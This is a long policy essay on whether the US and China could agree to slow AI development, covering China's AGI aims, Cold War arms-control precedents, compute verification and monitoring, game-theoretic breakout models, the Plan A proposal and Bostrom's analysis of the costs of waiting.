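An article in Transformer argues that American companies have exaggerated China's pursuit of AGI. It draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, and claims that the story of a US-China AI race may rest on basic misconceptions about what China wants from AI. American alarm dates from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the Chinese term that Americans now translate as "AGI" could safely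 be read at the time as "general-purpose AI".

Much of the Chinese government's conduct since then fits this view. Its leaders prioritize immediate applications over AGI, according to a New York Times report relayed by enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. Because China's population is shrinking and aging, the government wants robots in factories and digital versions of city specialists treating patients in poor rural areas. State-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors in the United States invested $285 billion in 2025, though that year the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars in additional funding.

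Chip purchases also suggest that China is preparing for a long contest. A government that expected the decisive race to end within two years would presumably want every chip it could get. Yet Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy with a license, while China builds its own chip industry. A less reassuring explanation is that Chinese developers could rent better chips in foreign data centers, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict only on 16 November.

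Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI is as transformative as Americans think. ChinaTechNews describes an article in which Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy spending on AI has not raised productivity much outside the technology sector.

But the evidence on the other side has grown stronger. China's 2026 Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, ChinaTalk notes, so the term can no longer be read as just another name for those models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI inevitable and only a step toward superintelligence that can improve itself, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*.

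Some companies are spending money on this vision. The day after Amodei's essay, Z.ai announced it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion, and would spend 60% of it on its next GLM model and a "fully self-trainable" system. That month, Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and engineers from ByteDance submitted a paper outlining a five-stage route to AI that improves its own code.

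These are plans, and Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Z.ai's $3 billion is also small compared with what the leading American companies spend. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese scientists mostly don't expect a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though this could change quickly.

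The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are seriously trying to build AGI, while the state supports AI mainly for economic growth and self-sufficiency, which is far short of a national crash program for superintelligence. China still might not stop if the United States did, because a company that only wants to stay close behind the leader will still reach AGI eventually, and may take the lead if the leader stops. A lack of interest in superintelligence doesn't make an agreement easy to reach, either. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence gives up little by promising not to build it, but it also sees less danger in continuing and less reason to accept inspections.

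### Might China slow down for its own reasons?

China already regulates AI more closely than the United States in some respects, and the party is very sensitive to anything that might weaken its control. In the week after Amodei's essay, Beijing published the third version of its framework for AI safety governance, which covers AI agents, cyberattacks that use frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own capabilities. Wagner describes the framework as a map of risks and an outline of how to respond. It can guide later rules, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

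A New York Times opinion article of 23 November predicted that China would go further, panicking over AI and clamping down on its own companies. If so, Americans who fear that a slowdown would hand China the lead should wait. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed this as fiction and pointed to "AI Plus", the government's program for spreading AI through the economy. Global Times is a state newspaper and would probably deny such a plan whether or not one existed, so its denial is weak evidence. A clampdown is plausible because an uncontrollable AI would threaten the party too. But the government could restrict only chatbots and political content and leave frontier research alone, which would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

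### What a follower gains or loses from a freeze

A freeze at today's level preserves the leader's position, so the follower usually has more to lose from it. The Brussels Times applies this argument to China, whose models have been catching up. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If Beijing accepted a limit now, it would be stopping just as these advantages were starting to help it.

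China's position in chips gives it the opposite incentive. If Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, as the figures Anthropic cites suggest, China's chances in a race get worse each year, and it might welcome a pause. Its gain would depend on what the agreement restricts. A ban on large training runs that didn't cover chip factories would give China time to build the computers it can't buy. Suppose this raised its chance of finishing first from 15% to 30%. Mutual restraint would then be worth 4.4 to China, instead of 3.2. At a harm of 2, that is more than the 4 it would get by exploiting an American pause, so China would have no reason to cheat.

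A short pause would not achieve this, since Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. It would also be hard to win support in Washington for an agreement that let China catch up in chips, because supporters of pacing there want the US lead to grow.

McGuire's call for pressure makes some sense in this model. If stricter controls cut China's chance of winning a race to 5%, a race with a harm of 1 would be worth only 1.4 to China, and China would prefer even an agreement that left it no chance of being first. But the same controls persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment, and they could lead it to retaliate.

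China has recently answered both restrictions and concessions in kind. China and the United States agreed on a tariff truce in October 2025 and later extended it to 10 January 2027. China also suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that matter for electronics and weapons. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This is probably the best evidence that Beijing will answer restraint with restraint, but it comes from trade, where each side can see within days whether the other has kept its word. Either side can also reverse a trade concession that isn't returned, whereas a country that loses its lead in AI may not get it back.

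### Two cases from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union tried restraint without inspections more than once. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing, the United States dozens of times, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September after six months of one-sided restraint.

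The next attempt was a conditional offer in August 1958. President Eisenhower said the United States would suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks would open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. After two last Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped for almost three years, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause continued even after Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume.

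The moratorium on nuclear testing ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb a day or two after announcing that it would resume testing. Over the next two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it had clearly been preparing for some time. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections.

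The moratorium shows that rivals can hold back for years without trusting each other if any violation would be obvious. It also shows that a country can hide its preparations and gain several months by moving first, which is about the size of the American lead in AI.

The second case, biological weapons, turned out worse. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced them and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own program. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated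 meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, once the second-ranking official at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans were hiding their program, just as the Soviets were hiding theirs. Real restraint may therefore have no more effect than a false claim of restraint if the other side can't see it. The rule on military AI that Bessent described has the same weakness, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer or an AI system chose a target.

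Nixon's decision did little harm to US security, since the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up a lead in AGI on equally weak assurances might lose far more. Two cases involving the Soviet Union also aren't enough to estimate how likely China would be to show restraint. The next section, on verification, considers how much of AI development is like an explosion that everyone can detect and how much is like a hidden laboratory.

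### Would the United States reciprocate?

Chinese commentators share the American worry that the other side would not slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that no company would slow down and that all of them "want others to slow down while they keep running". That was too sweeping, because OpenAI had by then paused some of its training, but the pause lasted only two weeks and had nothing to do with China. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under China's Commerce Ministry, said that Americans assume others will treat them as they would treat others.

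In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that three successive American administrations have differed in emphasis but have all assumed that China is the country's most important competitor in AI. Beijing would find it hard to tell whether a promise of restraint by any of them was more than a temporary pause in that competition.

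Trump's statements give China little to rely on. Asked about guardrails in May, he said they were hard to set up "when we are competing with each other", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September, in the same week that China's new framework listed recursive self-improvement as a risk, he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. On 19 November, the day he met Xi and one day before the "joint guardrails", he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Guo Shan, an economist interviewed by CNA, thought Trump was also less able to deliver whatever he had promised because Democrats had won both chambers of Congress earlier that month.

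Mutual doubt of this kind can prevent an agreement that both countries want. In RAND's stag hunt with a harm of 3, a country needed about 53% confidence that its rival would show restraint before restraint became the better choice. If Washington and Beijing are each only 40% confident, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right to doubt.

The size of the lead also makes agreement harder. Lawder reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent said in May he didn't think there would be talks with China about AI if China were ahead. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far would be enough. China has more reason to accept a freeze when the gap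 is small, so there may be no lead at which both countries would agree to slow down.

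## Could an agreement be verified and enforced in time?

Outside observers can easily detect a data center that uses as much power as a city, much as they can detect a nuclear test. But they can't tell from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a model the agreement forbids, so forbidden training could be hidden, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons laboratories were.

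### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to establish whether a country uses its declared chips as it says and whether it has undeclared ones. Most proposals start with the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it and governments can control where the hardware goes.

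Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Auditors at the factories could follow every new chip to its buyer and use sales records to find most of the older ones. Chips can also report their location, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report. Tracking chips is probably more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

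Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the total number of calculations that a training run may use. But Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that such totals are enough to expose secret development. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants evidence of every single computation that a model performs, and proposes to collect it like this:

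1. Small devices on the data center's cables, called network taps, copy what goes in and out of the AI servers.
2. The owner keeps the copies. The inspecting country receives only a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the owner altered the copy later.
3. The inspecting country picks some of the records at random, and the owner must enter them into a sealed computer that both sides have secured.
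4. That computer runs the same work again, checks that the result matches, and reports only what the two countries agreed to disclose.

Random checks are much better at catching large violations than small ones. If inspectors checked one record in 10,000, a secret training run that left 50,000 illegal records would have a 99.3% chance of being exposed, while someone who made 100 illegal requests would have only a 1% chance. This is a good tradeoff for an agreement about frontier training, since large violations are the ones that would change who is ahead.

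Research is the hardest thing to check, because a better training method can fit on a few pages. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research by law and verify the ban in several ways. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would make research public instead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors this because people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. But a country secretly cheating could read the same publications, and so would need to do less research of its own.

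### How long the tools would take to build

| What to check | Means | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centers are | Satellites, spies, whistleblowers | Available now |
| How many chips they hold | Sales records, visiting inspectors | Available now, if governments grant access |
| What the declared chips are doing | Network taps and repeated computations | One year to several years away |
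| The same, using monitors built into new chips | Redesigned hardware | Longer, since new chips take years to reach data centers |

The main disagreement is about the third row. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says the technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, expects that countries could verify rules for data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Cankaya wants equipment that engineers could install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a design that is still a working draft, and nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined government.

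If governments began serious work in early 2027, they could monitor data centers in 2028 on the optimistic estimate and around 2030 on the cautious one. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't intervene. On the shortest timelines, a full verification system would therefore come too late. On slightly longer ones, it would be ready only if work started well before the two countries reached an agreement. This is a reason to fund the engineering now, even if a treaty seems unlikely.

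A government in a hurry could sign a cruder agreement first. Confirming that a data center is switched off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work. Shutting down some sites completely would therefore require less new technology than a slowdown that lets customers keep using AI, but it would cost the companies far more.

### Is breakout too easy?

Aschenbrenner objects that breakout would be too easy for any treaty to hold. Nuclear arms control left more room for error. A few hidden warheads change little when each side has thousands. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later, so other countries had time to respond, although they used it badly. If a country were a few months from superintelligence when it signed, its rivals might have only those months to respond if it broke the agreement.

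Katzke and Futerman again reply that the countries are in a stag hunt, where imperfect verification can be enough. They think verification might be needed mostly at the beginning, since each year of compliance would give both sides more reason to trust each other. Their argument holds for a stag hunt, but a government that thinks it can control superintelligence may well be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they give no reason why that government would comply.

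The better reply is that most of a country's chips would be under inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The progress equation in Gan's model allows a rough check. Suppose a leading country hides 1.5% of its chips, gets no new ones and uses all the hidden chips for research. It would need about 15 years to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, compared with 18 months in an open race. If it hid 5% of its chips, it would need about eight years, and if it hid 10%, about six.

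These figures assume that the secret project learns nothing from anyone else, which is optimistic. They also apply only to a country that hides its project. A country could instead expel the inspectors and use everything it has. Other countries could detect that without network taps, but they would have to respond quickly.

Better technology would slowly weaken inspection. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. Once a university department's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors can't find every place where someone might train one. Alexander thinks that point is at most a few decades away.

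### When inspection is itself a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare when arming is so expensive. Coe and Vaynman's answer, as Katzke and Futerman report it, is that inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. An inspector who confirms that a base has none of the forbidden weapons also learns which other weapons are there. Some countries would rather pay for an arms race than let a rival learn that much.

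In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI has this problem in an extreme form. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's army. Inspectors checking AI might need to see algorithms, training data and how a country uses its models, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware. That could make weapons easier to limit, but it wouldn't slow anyone's progress toward AGI.

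Katzke and Futerman accept the argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would be easy to recognize, and no army or economy would depend on it before it was finished. Countries could also keep their military AI in other buildings, so that inspectors never came near it. This reasoning holds if superintelligence comes from a special government project, but it is weaker if superintelligence comes from the next commercial model of a company whose earlier models are already used in offices and ministries.

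Cankaya's design answers Coe and Vaynman more directly, because the confidential records never leave the building. If it works, inspectors could learn whether a training run was legal without learning how to repeat it. Whether an inspection gives away too much therefore depends partly on the same unfinished equipment as the timetable. Even with perfect equipment, a country planning sabotage could use a list of every large data center to choose targets.

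### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* takes the hard case, in which both countries would be tempted to cheat, and asks when an agreement could still hold. Each country values its own survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the two would share equally unless one of them broke out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. The payoffs follow:

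| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring can change that in four steps.

**A country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own program.** Restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0, while continuing to wait gives it 0.6, so its threat to restart is believable.

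**The risk of discovery deters cheating.** A cheater's payoff is 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't, while the payoff for complying is 2.5. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

**The time available determines how much monitoring that takes.** The response window is the time available to respond to a breakout before the violator benefits from it. If monitoring produces an average of *n* discoveries per month of cheating, the chance of at least one within a window of *t* months is 1 − *e*^(−*nt*). This reaches 32% when *nt* is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires an *n* of 0.032. At that rate a discovery takes 31 months on average, so the monitoring can fall far short of constant surveillance.

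**The gain from cooperation limits how much monitoring countries will accept.** Each country gains 1.5 if both pause rather than race. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 per unit of *n*, so neither will accept an *n* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

An agreement can hold only if the monitoring it needs is no more than the monitoring both countries will pay for:

ln[(breakout − race)/(pause − race)]/*t* ≤ (pause − race)/price of monitoring.

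With Gan's numbers, 0.383/*t* must be at most 0.056, so the response window must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The result partly supports Aschenbrenner. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. Governments facing a possible decisive strategic advantage might want more protection than that. Cutting the success rate to 10% within a 12-month window would require monitoring that costs each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even spending that whole gain on monitoring would give the countries only a 49% chance of discovering a breakout in time. Gan's agreement therefore depends on rivals weighing their expected payoffs, and gives little protection against a leader who is inclined to gamble.

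Gan's price covers only resources. If a country also worried about the secrets inspectors might learn, as Coe and Vaynman expect, its price would be higher. At twice Gan's price, no agreement is possible, even on the first day.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main case, the response window for a breakout by the follower is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart. The catch-up time starts at 12 months, based on the earlier calculation for a follower six months behind. While both countries pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it can use and the sooner it catches up.

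| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (*n*) | Most that countries will accept | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 0.056 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

After month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the countries gain by pausing, so they would rather race. Inspectors comparing the two countries' models would notice no change at that point, because the visible gap would be as wide as on the first day.

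The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
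| The leader would get 60% of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

(With cheaper monitoring, the agreement holds until so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that a cheater couldn't catch up before it ended.)

Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. If the agreement commits the follower to the leader's faster safety program, the risk during a pause falls from 10% to 6.8% in Gan's illustration, and the payoff from pausing rises to 2.6, up from 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will spend more to prevent it. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

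Waiting until the two countries have equal computing power would make an agreement harder to enforce. As the last row of the table shows, the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Whether an agreement is possible at all would then depend on the cost of monitoring. At half of Gan's figure for that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

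### How far to trust the dates

The finding that the window shrinks is more solid than the limit of month 18.9. The window shrinks whenever a country's usable computing power grows during a pause, but the limit depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and a price of monitoring that nobody has measured. It also depends on an assumption about the leader's own window. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the limit comes earlier, at month 12.4.

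Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's paused systems, even if the leader would still finish first. If only finishing first counted, the follower would gain nothing by breaking out. Gan's definition fits a world in which a country could use a brief lead to do something irreversible.

More danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. The game uses a 40% risk for a race, but Gan's simulation of the same race gives 80%. With the simulated risks, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first be too afraid of a race to restart, so its threat to do so wouldn't be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little by pausing that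 the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Monitoring also doesn't rule out mutual racing. If each country expects the other to advance, both will, even after signing an agreement and paying for inspectors. An agreement could work when the condition holds, but each government would still need some other reason to believe that the other intends to comply.

The game assumes that every discovery of cheating is correct. In practice, a software error or a cosmic ray may cause a hash mismatch. Cankaya worries that a cheater could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that a government that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Both countries would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm, and the investigation would use up part of the response window. A two-month investigation would have about the same effect as the two-month restart delay in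 the table.

### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a pause of this kind, and Gan uses it as the test case. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers, which each side's auditors can inspect. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In 2035 the two countries pause development with AI at the level of top human experts, and they use these systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. Development resumes in 2040. Other countries can join, and in return they get access to the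 AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

On Gan's main assumptions, Plan A fails because its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement would last. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit only to about month 37 of the pause. By month 60, if the same equations still applied, research capacity would have grown 32-fold and the follower could catch up in a little over a month.

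But those assumptions let a cheater secretly run its whole program, which Plan A's chip controls are supposed to prevent. Suppose the follower can use only a hidden 1.5% of its chips, devotes them all to research and can't add to them. In Gan's equations, it would then take about 30 months to catch up, even if it kept learning from the leader at the usual rate. Because the hidden stock doesn't grow, that time is the same whenever the cheating begins. Deterring this cheating would take less than a quarter of the monitoring that countries are willing to pay for. So the plan depends much more on how completely inspectors account for the chips than on how long the pause lasts.

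The shrinking window would still matter if a country openly left the deal and took over its licensed data centers. The other countries would know at once, but late in the pause they might have only weeks to restart. As a partial solution, Plan A proposes putting each side's newest computers where the other side could reach them, so a country that left would lose some of the computers it hoped to use.

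The comparison with Gan is also inexact because Plan A pauses later. Countries in Gan's model stop when AI can automate software engineering, but under Plan A they stop when AI reaches the level of top experts, which is where Gan's model ends. The next step is superintelligence, and nobody knows how many chips that would take. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team remains substantially uncertain about secret projects and that its members had different intuitions.

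*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how governments would monitor all use of computing power but has no procedures for deciding how to respond to what they find. Two governments looking at the same records could still disagree about whether a new model is safe enough to raise the limit. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses. He points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

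### Making companies comply

A government can't promise another country that its companies will hold back unless it can make them. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six American technology companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law, and it sets no limit on training that a foreign inspector could check. A binding rule could require a license for every large data center and let a regulator cut off chips to any company that exceeded a training limit. The United States would need a rule like this before it could sign an agreement like Plan A. Until then, even if the Chinese government trusted the American president, it couldn't be sure that OpenAI or Anthropic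 would do as he had promised.

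## Which mistake costs more, racing wrongly or holding back wrongly?

Governments have to choose between racing and restraint before anyone knows how hard alignment is, whether China would reciprocate or whether inspections would work. They could be wrong about any of these, so it matters which mistake would do more harm.

### The two mistakes and the flip point

Suppose a country can race or hold back, and one of the two is a mistake. Racing might be the mistake because AI is hard to control and extra time would have helped, or holding back might be the mistake because alignment is easy and a rival keeps racing.

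| | Racing is the mistake | Holding back is the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | Humans lose control of AI, a rival starts a war to stop the project, or a small group gains permanent power | No error |
| **Hold back** | No error | New medicines and economic growth arrive later, the lead disappears, and a rival may come to dominate |

Write *R* for the harm that wrongful racing adds, *H* for the harm that wrongful restraint adds, and *p* for the probability that racing is the mistake. The expected avoidable harm is *pR* from racing and (1 − *p*)*H* from holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice if

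*p* < *H*/(*R* + *H*),

which has the same form as the threshold *W*/(*W* + *D*) for building superintelligence alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm. If racing is the mistake, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, so *R* is 30. If holding back is the mistake, the delay does 2 units of harm and adds a 20% chance that a rival dominates. Domination counts as 40 units, so that risk adds 8, and *H* is 10. A government should then hold back if it sees more than a 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, chance that racing is the mistake. If it considers domination as bad as catastrophe, *H* rises to 22 and the threshold to 42%.

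*R* and *H* include only harm that the other choice would have avoided, so a disaster that would happen either way counts toward neither.

### An attempt to estimate the numbers

A simulation published online in 2024 tried to make this comparison for the United States and China. On its scale, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure is worth 1. The table shows the average inputs, and the last column multiplies them.

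| Who builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the United States holds back | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The simulation put China only a year behind and drew each country's arrival date independently from a wide range, so the United States won the race only about 53% of the time. At those odds, racing was worth about 0.75 on average, slightly more than the 0.72 from holding back. The author had expected the opposite. Trying to set up a consortium was better than racing if it had a 20% chance of success, but not if it had a 10% chance. With average inputs, the break-even chance was about 12%.

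One commenter objected that the simulation's conclusion was built into its assumptions. The simulation's author had written that success at alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is and not much on effort, whereas the usual complaint about races is that they reward developers who put in less effort. The author replied that the simulation did let restraint lower China's risk by five points, but conceded that effort might matter more than that.

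The objection is largely right. Racing wins because the simulation assumes that a hurried United States (10% risk) is safer than an unhurried China (15%). If hurrying raised the American risk to 17%, or if an unhurried China could lower its risk to 11%, holding back would win. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a few points, and the author personally put the chance of doom at about 55%.

Another commenter suggested that the two countries' dates should move together, because both depend on how hard AI is to build. This correction helps the case for racing. If China arrived a year after the United States, give or take a year, the United States would win about 84% of the time. Racing would then be worth 0.82, and trying to set up a consortium would need a 38% chance of success to beat it. A third commenter pointed out that a country can campaign for a treaty and keep racing until its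 rival signs. The simulation doesn't include that option, and its rivals don't respond to each other.

### Is only one of the mistakes permanent?

A common argument for restraint is that nobody can undo extinction, but a country that holds back by mistake can change its mind and speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, makes a version of this argument. Tan describes the losses from delay as finite and recoverable, and the harm from launching too early as potentially unlimited. He therefore thinks it may be good for policy to err toward delay.

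Whether a country can recover from holding back depends on its lead and on what the winner gains. With a six-month lead, it could stop for three months and still be ahead. But if it let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, speeding up afterwards would not help. Falling behind may then be as permanent as losing control of AI, though people would still be alive and might have some chance of a decent future.

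A pause may also be hard to end for political reasons. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, particularly if a strict worldwide agreement left nowhere for development to continue. The government apparatus that enforced the ban might also become totalitarian.

An estimate of *R* should already include everything humanity would lose forever. People sometimes add a further penalty because the loss is permanent, but this counts permanence twice. Permanence is a separate reason to wait only if more information is on the way and the country can still act on it when it arrives.

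### What does delay cost people alive today?

Delay also harms people permanently. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could save many of those who would otherwise die later. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play that game is safe.

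His calculations count only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

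Waiting may be better than either if AI becomes safer in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. People should wait until that risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and they should launch once the risk falls to 19%. The table lists some waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

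| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start | 80% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting helps little when safety work achieves almost nothing, and it can be short when safety work goes fast. The longest waits come when safety work progresses at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

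Many of these waits are probably too short, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom's 2.5% yearly chance of dying comes from spreading deaths evenly over time. But only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people alive now are not yet old. With 0.76% in the formula, the eight-month wait grows to about 11 years. The right wait is somewhat shorter, since today's population would age during it, but still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

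Delay also harms some people more than others. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor launching sooner.

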